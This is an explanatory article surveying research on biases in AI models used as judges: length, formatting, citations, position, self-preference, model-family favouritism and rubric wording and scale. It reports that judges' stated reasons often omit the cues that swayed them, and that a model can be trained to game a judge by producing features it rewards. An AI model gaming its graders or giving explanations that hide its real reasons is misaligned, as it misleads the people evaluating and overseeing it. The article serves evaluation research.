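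Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer in every pair with equal content, but that obvious filler counted against an answer. Of their 15 judges, cheap models such as Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured elaboration, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did. The evidence for the strongest models is limited to one to three sets of answers each.

### Formatting, citations and ten other biases

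Style bias can be larger than length bias. When Soumik's judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown (simple formatting with headings, bold type and lists), four of the five strongly preferred markdown, and the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 76 percentage points more often than plain prose. Because the formatting might make answers easier to read, two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges that preferred it chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, though two people are too few to measure it precisely.

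Newer judges also respond to citations that add nothing. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source labels and repeated evidence to answers without changing their substance. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%. Extra length did not explain the effect, and source labels alone produced much of it.

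The broadest comparison is JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. It covers twelve biases: position, length, appeals to authority, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery, emotional tone, concrete detail, gender, race, a claim about what most people prefer, and a phrase that makes the second answer look like a correction of the first.

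The benchmark starts with pairs of answers that people have compared. For biases of wording and style, a model removes the feature being tested from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. A stronger model then checks that the better answer is still better. The score is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change, so lower is better.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Claimed majority | Position | All twelve |
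|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 22.6% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 25.2% | 30.8% | 42.4% |

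Prometheus did worst overall, although its developers trained it specifically to grade. The stronger general models have different weaknesses, so a judge with a low overall figure may still be unsuitable for a particular use. For example, a team comparing a wordy bot with a terse one would have reason to avoid o4-mini.

These percentages overstate how much accuracy the better judges lost, because some verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 4,504 verdicts, 384 changed from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by more than 21. The position test puts the better answer first and then moves it to second, so it misses judges that favour the second answer. All the judges in the study predate 2026.

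### Explanations often leave out the shortcut

A judge's explanations don't reliably reveal these biases. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) took 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative writing and attached invented labels, for example dating one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. They then swapped the labels. On the factual pairs, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. On the creative writing, the change for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either.

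Conversely, Qwen3-235B mentioned labels giving the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, although swapping those labels changed its choices by only 3 points.

The six judges were older models, and the prompt asked for only a brief reason, which may have encouraged omissions. The labels are also a different kind of cue from length and order. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, judges that chose the answer with citations nearly always mentioned the sources. But they often described that answer as better supported, which would sound like a good reason to anyone who didn't know the two answers had the same content.

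### What swapping, ties and instructions can fix

Judging each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, balances position bias across the two verdicts but doesn't remove length or style bias. Its measured benefit depends on how the benchmark treats ties. On MT-Bench, where people could call a tie, Soumik found that swapping raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, swapping lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, since a judge that is right in one order and wrong in the other gets no credit for the resulting tie.

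In Zarei and colleagues' tests, letting the judge declare a tie made verdicts less consistent across the two answer orders in six of eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's rate of inconsistent verdicts rose from 27% to 39%. It made fewer complete reversals but often declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

Combining a tie option with a written analysis of each summary worked better. When judges graded four qualities separately, using both measures reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with using neither. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because grading the qualities separately had often made the judges less consistent. Compared with asking only for the better summary, the combination did better in seven settings and worse in one. With the combination, the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and more than half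 were ties in both orders. The researchers had no human verdicts, so they could not tell how many of those ties were right.

Instructions can reduce a judge's bias toward style. In Soumik's tests, asking for step-by-step analysis cut Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 68 to 49 points. But stricter instructions can overcorrect. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion. One answer in each pair gave the full reasoning, while the other left out a step and added citations. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs.

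With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer essentially every time. The researchers then told the judges to put correctness first and ignore citation style, but to use complete reasoning as a tiebreaker. Claude chose the complete answer only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79%, and both called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer 2% of the time. This is less surprising, because that prompt required a tie when the answers differed only in details such as the completeness of their reasoning.

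The stricter prompts removed the preference for citations, and judges still caught clearly wrong answers, so a team that tested only identical and clearly wrong answers would have thought the fix worked. Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost distinctions by converting both answers into a standard record of claims, reasoning and omissions, then comparing the records. With this method, GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time. It cost more than five times as much as a single call, and the first step may do much of the grading, since it notes what each answer leaves out.

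### Choosing the highest score

Small errors matter more when a team uses a judge to choose between many options. Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts for its bot and keeps the one with the highest score. If all 20 are equally good and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will score about 3.7 points (1.87 standard deviations) above the average by luck alone. With 100 prompts, the expected gap is about 5 points. Noise of 2 points is realistic, since a 90% pass rate measured on 225 questions has about that much sampling error. The gap will be smaller if every prompt is tested on the same questions, because some of the noise will then be common to all the scores.

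The remedy is to score the winner again on new questions. If it was only lucky, its score will tend to fall back to the average.

New questions don't remove bias, though. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers, each with exactly five that were fully correct, and made some of the answers more elaborate regardless of quality. They then ranked the answers by how many comparisons they won. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the top five contained half of the correct answers on average, and with GPT-4o-mini, 56%. More comparisons did not help, because the rankings settled on the wrong answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five, though in very small tests.

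Developers can also game a judge by training a model to produce whatever features the judge rewards. The shop could get the same result by accident. If one of its 20 prompts makes the bot add headings and a list of sources, that prompt may win on both the original questions and new ones, even if the bot gets no more refund dates right.

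## Whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than equally good outputs from other models. If the shop builds its support bot on the same model it uses as a judge, and the bot beats a rival, the shop can't tell whether its bot is better or the judge favoured it.

In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues suggested that judges might favour their own answers, but the current debate began with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). They had models choose between summaries of news articles, and the models favoured their own. Models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly, which suggested that recognition might cause the preference.

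### Better answers, guesses and favouritism

A judge may vote for its own answer because that answer is better. If its reply correctly gives 5 April as the last day for a refund and the rival's reply gives 31 March, the judge should choose its own.

A judge that picks its own wrong answer may also be guessing. Suppose its reply wrongly gives 31 March, the rival's correctly gives 5 April, and the judge has not seen the refund policy. It can't tell which date is right, so it will choose its own reply about half the time. A model that got a question wrong is also likely to struggle to grade other answers to it, so guesses are most common on questions where voting for itself is a mistake.

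The judge shows self-preference only if it accepts 31 March in its own reply but would have rejected an answer of the same quality from another model.

Early studies counted how often a judge chose its own answer, which mixes bias with guesses and with votes for answers that were better. Later studies used tasks with known answers and looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. This excludes votes for better answers, but it still counts guesses as bias.

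### Measuring unearned credit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as the share of votes a judge gives itself minus the share it deserves. They split it into two parts:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognised merit

Accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Unearned credit is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and unrecognised merit is the probability that it votes against its own answer when that answer is better.

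Suppose a judge's answers are better in 70% of comparisons. It votes for itself with probability 0.9 when its answer is better and 0.4 when it is worse. Then:

bias = 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05

The judge gives itself 75% of the votes and deserves 70%, so its bias is 0.05. That figure is the net result of larger errors that partly cancel out. If the judge voted for its own answer in only 83% of the cases where that answer was better, its bias would be almost zero, but it would still vote for its own answer in 40% of the cases where it was worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore study unearned credit separately.

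An unearned credit of 0.4 could still come entirely from guessing. To test this, the researchers took each question on which the judge's answer had lost to a reference model's answer. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the reference answer, and ran the judge again. If the judge votes for the substitute 35% of the time, only 0.05 of the 0.4 can be self-preference.

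The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes on AlpacaEval, with Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Votes for its own losing answer | Votes for another model's losing answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
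| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge performs close to chance. The largest judge accepts one in ten of the other models' losing answers but more than a fifth of its own.

Without this control, the small models appear the most biased towards their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models, using the same Qwen2.5 family and the same opponent. It reported a bias of 41.7 points for the 0.5B model and 2.1 for the 14B model, and concluded that larger models are less biased. Its measure accounts for the quality of the answers but not for guessing, and the control reverses the order.

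### How much of the measured bias was guessing

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to a total of 37,448 evaluation pairs from four earlier studies. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

The 89.6% appears to be the mean of the percentage reductions for 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured the substitute more than its own answer. The results are easier to interpret in percentage points. Across the same 50 combinations, judges voted for their own losing answers about 39% of the time and for other models' losing answers about 34% of the time, a difference of about 5 points.

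On news summaries, where the debate began, GPT-4 showed the opposite of self-preference. It voted for its own losing summaries just under half the time and for other models' losing summaries 67% to 70% of the time. This result is less certain than the others because GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, and the other summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. The losing answers are more closely matched in quality on maths questions, where an answer can be marked wrong regardless of which model wrote it.

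The remaining bias varies by benchmark and judge. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, seven of eleven judges showed no bias. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the difference was 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19 for Qwen2.5 72B, although these figures come from only 58 and 50 questions. The control also changes which judges look risky. On coding tasks, Qwen2.5 72B was among the judges least likely to vote for their own wrong answers, but it had the largest difference once the researchers subtracted its votes for other models' wrong answers.

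### Criteria that a program can check

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested whether judges favour their own answers even when the criteria are clear. It used two benchmarks on which a program can determine the right verdict. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with automatic tests. Twelve models answered the tasks. The same twelve then judged, without running the checks, whether every output followed each instruction or passed each test.

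The researchers counted false passes, where a judge accepts an output that actually fails. They divided each judge's false-pass rate on its own outputs by its average rate on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, so a judge that is equally lenient towards all models also gets a ratio of 1.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The counts show how it could have both a high ratio and high accuracy.

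| Code that GPT-5 judged | Tests the code failed | False passes | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 337 | 128 | 38.0% |
| From ten unrelated models | 17,722 | 252 | 1.4% |

(The ratio of 20 uses the average of the ten models' separate rates, which is 1.9%.)

GPT-5 judged code from twelve models, including itself, on 5,685 tests each, giving roughly 68,000 verdicts. Its 128 false passes on its own code are 0.2% of these, so correcting them all would hardly change its overall accuracy. GPT-5's code rarely fails a test, which leaves few chances for a false pass, and overall accuracy depends mostly on the verdicts about the other eleven models.

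The ratio also makes the practical effect look larger than it is. The 128 false passes add about 2.3 points to GPT-5's pass rate, while the average unrelated model gains about 0.4 points. GPT-5 therefore has an advantage of roughly 2 points, ignoring any correct code that it wrongly fails. That could change which of two closely matched strong models ranks higher, but it would not make a weak model score like a strong one.

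Strong models also make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch. To allow for this, the researchers compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5 times as likely to pass its own failed code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7 times as likely as GPT-oss-120B's (an open-weight model from OpenAI) and 12 times as likely as Qwen3 235B's. Each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, so the exact figures are uncertain, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

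GPT-5 may pass its own faulty code because it repeats its mistakes. If it misread a problem when writing the code, it may misread it the same way when judging, and so pass its own error while catching those of other models. GPT-oss-120B's verdicts are consistent with this explanation. It wrongly passed GPT-5's failures at 9 times the normal rate, but its own at only 6 times. The cause matters little to the company comparing two coding assistants, because the score is too high either way.

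### Medical answers without a known grade

The same researchers then studied HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that judges grade against written criteria. No program can check these verdicts, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. They also subtracted each judge's general leniency or strictness.

Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B showed almost no bias when scoring themselves. The Gemma figure overstates self-preference, because six other judges also overrated Gemma, by 3 to 5 points. GPT-5's rating of itself differs more clearly from the other judges' ratings, since nine of the other eleven rated it below the reference.

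Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on 620 questions that US physicians had asked while treating patients. Eight models answered every question. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers, in random order and without the models' names. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

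All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows five of the judges. The score bias is the same comparison using the judges' ratings from 0 to 5 instead of their rankings.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | How often it ranks its own answer above a rival's | Places closer to first than other judges put it | Score bias |
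|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Most judges agreed that Claude Opus 5's answers were the best, although a simple win rate would make that model look the most biased. The gap is more striking for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose win rate corresponds to an average rank of about 1.7 for its own answers, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but still ranked them near the top because it scored the other models' answers even lower.

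Guessing can't explain most of these results. A judge that ranked answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5. Random ranking would make Claude Opus 5 look biased against itself and would hardly change the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were already near the middle. It would move Qwen 3.8 27B's weak answers up, so Qwen's small effect could be noise.

Another reason the 1.22 is slightly too high is that a judge that moves its own answer up also moves the others down, which widens the gap between judges by about a seventh. The comparison is with other models, not with physicians, whose review is unfinished. If physicians agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about its answers, its 2.94 places would reflect good judgement.

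The effect did not depend on the rubric, since it was 1.26 places when judges ranked answers on overall quality alone. It was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

### Related models and shared training data

A judge may also favour models from its own family, meaning models that one developer built in a similar way. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four older open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Models from each family judged pairs of answers from all four families, with each pair shown in both orders, but no model judged its own answers.

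Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers can confuse bias with answer quality. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi looked neutral, but Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Across the four families, the measure almost perfectly tracked answer quality.

Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families now showed a preference for their own answers, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Adding human verdicts on answer quality to the analysis did not reduce the effect, although the two people whose labels the researchers used agreed on only two thirds of the items.

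Familiarity may explain much of this. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token as text from other families. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the estimated effect of sharing a family by 61%. But the same features could make an answer both predictable and attractive to the judge, so this doesn't prove that judges prefer text because it is predictable.

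A judge and a model can be connected even if they have different family names. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a judge can favour models trained on text it generated. This could affect the shop if it used GPT-5 to write practice conversations, trained a small open-weight model on them, and then used GPT-5 to compare that bot with a rival. The bot might have picked up GPT-5's habits from the conversations.

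Experiments by Chen and colleagues are consistent with this. When they trained two different types of model on the same data, each model showed a weaker preference for its own answers over the other's, as one would expect if the two had started to write alike.

### When the judge sees who wrote the answer

A judge can have any of these preferences without knowing that it wrote an answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested the effect of authorship separately, using a task in which the models wrote nothing themselves. Ten models each picked 20 sentences that would make a good story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. The selections had no writing style to recognise, but they did reflect each model's tastes, and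 a simple program could identify the source of half of them, against 10% by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's strictness, the difference fell to 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same ratings. With those two included, the difference was 0.18 points, although self-preference was not significant in a statistical model that let the effect vary between judges. Individual judges varied considerably, so an average near zero doesn't mean that every judge was neutral.

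Chae and colleagues told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The first label raised ratings by 0.43 points compared with the second, and it made no difference whether the label was true. All ten judges gave higher ratings with the first label than with the second. Six of them rated selections labelled as their own higher than with no label, and selections labelled as another model's lower.

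The effect was smaller for full research proposals, where the overall rating changed by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The label "your own" lowered ratings for feasibility, so it doesn't always make a judge more generous.

By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues attached the real model names to the medical answers, judges' average preference for their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" may be a weaker cue than "your own", because it marks an answer as the judge's own only if the judge can identify itself by that name.

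### What the conflicting results support

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Much of the self-preference reported in early studies came from weak judges guessing. Roytburg and colleagues' control shows this most clearly for small models on questions with known answers. The remaining 10.4% is an average over models that are now old, so it is a poor guide to a judge like GPT-5, which guesses less and has a larger measured preference on some tasks.

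Strong judges still show a smaller preference for their own written answers, even when the criteria are objective, names are hidden or several judges grade the same answer. Familiar wording, repeated mistakes and shared ideas about what makes a good answer could each produce it. Chae and colleagues' unlabelled test removed the wording, and the average effect almost disappeared. If shared ideas about a good story were the cause, judges should still have favoured their own selections. Wording is therefore a more likely explanation than shared ideas, at least for that task.

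The evidence that judges favour answers because they recognise them as their own is weaker. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that, on LiveCodeBench, nine open-weight judges had a combined ratio of 1.88 for code they identified as their own and 0.72 for their own code they failed to identify. But familiar-looking code may be easier both to identify and to accept. Chae and colleagues showed that a direct claim of authorship changes ratings, but most benchmarks don't include such claims.

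### Hiding authorship, changing judges and using panels

Hiding names does no harm, but it removes little of the preference. All eight medical judges favoured their own answers without seeing any names. Avoiding phrases such as "your answer" is more useful, especially in systems where a model drafts a reply, grades it and then revises it.

Rewriting the answers hides more of their original style. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. This reduced the measured bias from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Their measure includes guessing, so it is unclear how much of the reduction was in self-preference. Rewriting can also repair or damage an answer, but the shop wants to grade the reply its customers will see.

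Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably reduce self-preference. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, it helped some judges and made others worse. On IFEval, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6.

A judge from another family avoids the direct conflict of interest. If one bot runs on GPT and its rival on Claude, the shop could use Gemini as the judge. But this only helps if the judge grades well. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 235B showed no self-preference, with a ratio of 0.83, but only 65% of its verdicts were correct. GPT-5 favoured itself by about 2 points, which is a small problem compared with that many errors.

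Panels combine the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote, so that no single judge's preference decides the result. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested a panel of the largest model from each of five families. On LiveCodeBench, the panel's self-preference ratio for GPT-5's code was 4.2, compared with 20 when GPT-5 judged alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's code, it was 1.3, compared with 1.8. On IFEval, where most judges had little self-preference, the panel made no clear difference. Across all possible panels of two to six judges, the members' average ratio was higher when the members were more accurate, and no lower when they came from more families. GPT-5, the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, also had by far the highest ratio there.

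Majority voting works best when judges make different mistakes, but these five judges often made the same ones. On items that all twelve models had failed, the judges tended to wrongly pass the same outputs. Their votes therefore provide less evidence than five independent votes would. This problem can be severe, as the title of Kohli's (2026) study, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, indicates.

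The choice of judges on a panel can also change which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues compared the verdicts of a panel that had one judge from each of the four model families they studied with those of panels in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcome, a win or a tie, changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of those changes come from other differences between judges, such as position bias, which was severe in Gemma. Removing one family from the four-family panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family.

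The shop would do best to use a few accurate judges from model families that supplied neither bot, and to report each judge's result separately. If the judges rank the two bots differently, an average hides a disagreement that the shop's staff should look into.

If the shop has to use the model behind its own bot as the judge, it can adapt Roytburg and colleagues' control. Staff would collect wrong replies to the same questions from the shop's bot and from other bots, then count how many of each the judge passes. With 100 wrong replies from each source, if the judge passed 20% of those from the shop's bot and 10% of the others, the difference would be only just distinguishable from chance. A test of this size can therefore detect a large preference, but not one of 2 percentage points.

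## How the wording and scale of a rubric change the score

Rubric sensitivity is how much an output's score changes when only the rubric changes. Some changes should alter the score. If the shop used to accept "early April" as a deadline and now requires the exact date, some replies should lose marks. If it loosens the rubric to reduce false alarms, more replies should pass. But if it reverses a five-point scale so that 1 is the best grade, or replaces "clear" with "easy to understand", the grades should stay the same after any conversion, because the standard hasn't changed.

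Researchers differ on which changes turn a rubric into a new one. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as changes that a reliable judge should ignore, but treats a rubric with reordered items as in effect a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) treats a reordered rubric as the same rubric. In that study, GPT-4o-mini graded with an original rubric, a reordered one and a reworded one. Scores tended to shift more when the judge worked directly from the rubric's text than when the method first converted the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and adjusted the scores afterwards.

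### One reply under three rubrics

Suppose the judge has the shop's refund policy and the delivery date, so it can identify 31 March as the wrong deadline. It grades the bot's friendly reply under three rubrics. The grades are invented.

| Rubric | Grade out of 10 |
|---|---|
| "How helpful is this reply?" | 6 |
| "How helpful is this reply? A reply with the wrong deadline can score at most 2, however friendly it is." | 2 |
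| Four yes-or-no items with equal weights | 5 (2 of 4 items) |

The judge detects the wrong date each time. With the vague criterion, it has to decide how much the date matters compared with the tone and the instructions. The detailed criterion sets this weight in advance. The checklist does too, but badly, because a correct date counts for no more than politeness.

Weights can fix this, and they can also change which bot wins. Here a strict judge grades both bots' replies.

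| Item | Friendly reply | "5 April." | Equal weights | Deadline-first weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 5 April as the last day | No | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| States that the 30 days run from delivery | No | No | 1 | 2 |
| Explains how to make the request | Yes | No | 1 | 2 |
| Is polite | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the friendly reply wins by 50% to 25%. With the other weights, it loses by 30% to 50%, although the judge's verdicts are the same. The wording of the second item also affects the result. If the item only required the reply to count from delivery, the judge could pass "5 April.", since no other starting date gives that answer. The two replies would then tie under equal weights.

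Weights seem to matter less on average than this example suggests. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the judges' verdicts on each item fixed and compared several ways of combining them. Weighting the items did not consistently improve accuracy, and with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge the gain was only 0.27 percentage points. But a stable average can hide reversals in both directions, so the weights could still change which of two bots a shop chooses.

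A single heavily weighted item can also magnify a disagreement between judges. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested AI agents that search the medical literature to answer clinical questions. An agent earns 5 points for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right, but loses 6 for fabricating a citation and 4 for citing an irrelevant source. A second judge regraded the answers and agreed with the first on 94% of the items. Most of the disagreements were about the penalty for irrelevant sources, and they changed the agents' ranking, although the scores were already too close to rank the agents reliably.

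Judges may agree less on minor rubric items, which is some reason to give those items little weight. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on reports from AI research tools. The two judges' kappa was 0.48 on "nice-to-have" items, 0.57 on supporting items and 0.53 on core ones.

### The length of the scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders give equivalent grades on different scales, such as 3.5 out of 5 and 7 out of 10. Six language models and twelve graduate students graded the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They could use fractions, so the shorter scales were no coarser than the longer ones.

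The researchers compared the models' average grade with the students' average using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two always match and near 0 when real differences between the items explain almost none of the variation in grades. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one group consistently gives higher grades.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
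| STS-B (how similar two sentences are) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false beliefs) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–10 scale did worst overall but best on MT-Bench. With only 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences could be due to chance. The overall advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is also small, and it nearly disappears for individual judges such as GPT-4o (0.816 against 0.810). A team therefore has some reason to avoid 0–10, but switching between 0–5 and 0–100 will probably make little difference.

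The grading task made a bigger difference than the scale. The average correlation between each model's own grades on the three scales was about 0.94 for sentence similarity but only 0.74 for MT-Bench. The judges ran at temperature 1, so some of the inconsistency across scales would have appeared even if they had used the same scale three times.

### The direction of the scale

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the scale from this kind of noise. Seven judges graded outputs from five benchmarks with the usual rubric, where the highest number is the best grade, and with a reversed one, where 1 is best. The descriptions of each quality level stayed the same. To compare the results on a five-point scale, the researchers subtracted each reversed grade from 6, so a 1 became a 5.

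They also ran the usual rubric a second time as a baseline. The table shows results for four of the judges on the SummEval summaries, and its last column gives the extra disagreement when the scale is reversed.

| Judge | Same grade, usual scale twice | Same grade, usual and reversed scales | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
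| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 look equally robust in the middle column, but Gemma is much more sensitive to the reversal, because it almost never changes a grade without it. The reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them.

Reversing the rubric seems to change GPT-4o-mini's grades systematically, rather than just confuse a model that has probably seen far more scales on which 5 is the best grade. On a subset of the summaries, it repeated its own grades 90% of the time on the usual scale and 87% of the time on the reversed one, but its grades on the two scales matched only 65% of the time. These results don't show which scale is more accurate.

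The reversal also changed the top-ranked system on BiGGen-Bench, which tests a range of abilities, for two of the seven judges. The other five judges' scores put the systems in the same order in both directions.

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to grade in both directions and average the results. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, this made judges agree slightly more with people in 13 of 14 cases. On the three benchmarks with pairs of answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases, by up to about 3 points. Some of that gain probably comes from breaking ties, since an average of two whole-number grades can end in a half. Averaging also requires twice as much grading, so a team that uses yes-or-no items has little reason to adopt it.

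Reversing the scale usually had less effect on scores for criteria that the judge could check against something. For six of the seven judges, it had the least effect on scores for a summary's consistency with its source, and the most on scores for coherence or relevance.

### Verdicts that a program can predict from the rubric alone

A judge's verdict should depend on the answer as well as the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could predict a judge's verdicts without seeing the answers. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, grade answers from four other models against about 43,000 criteria from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. They then trained a text classifier on the criteria and verdicts. On criteria not used in training, its scores on standard classification measures, adjusted for how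 common each verdict was, were above 0.5 and sometimes above 0.8.

This alone doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Almost every reply about a headache will advise rest, and few will ask about pregnancy, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria.

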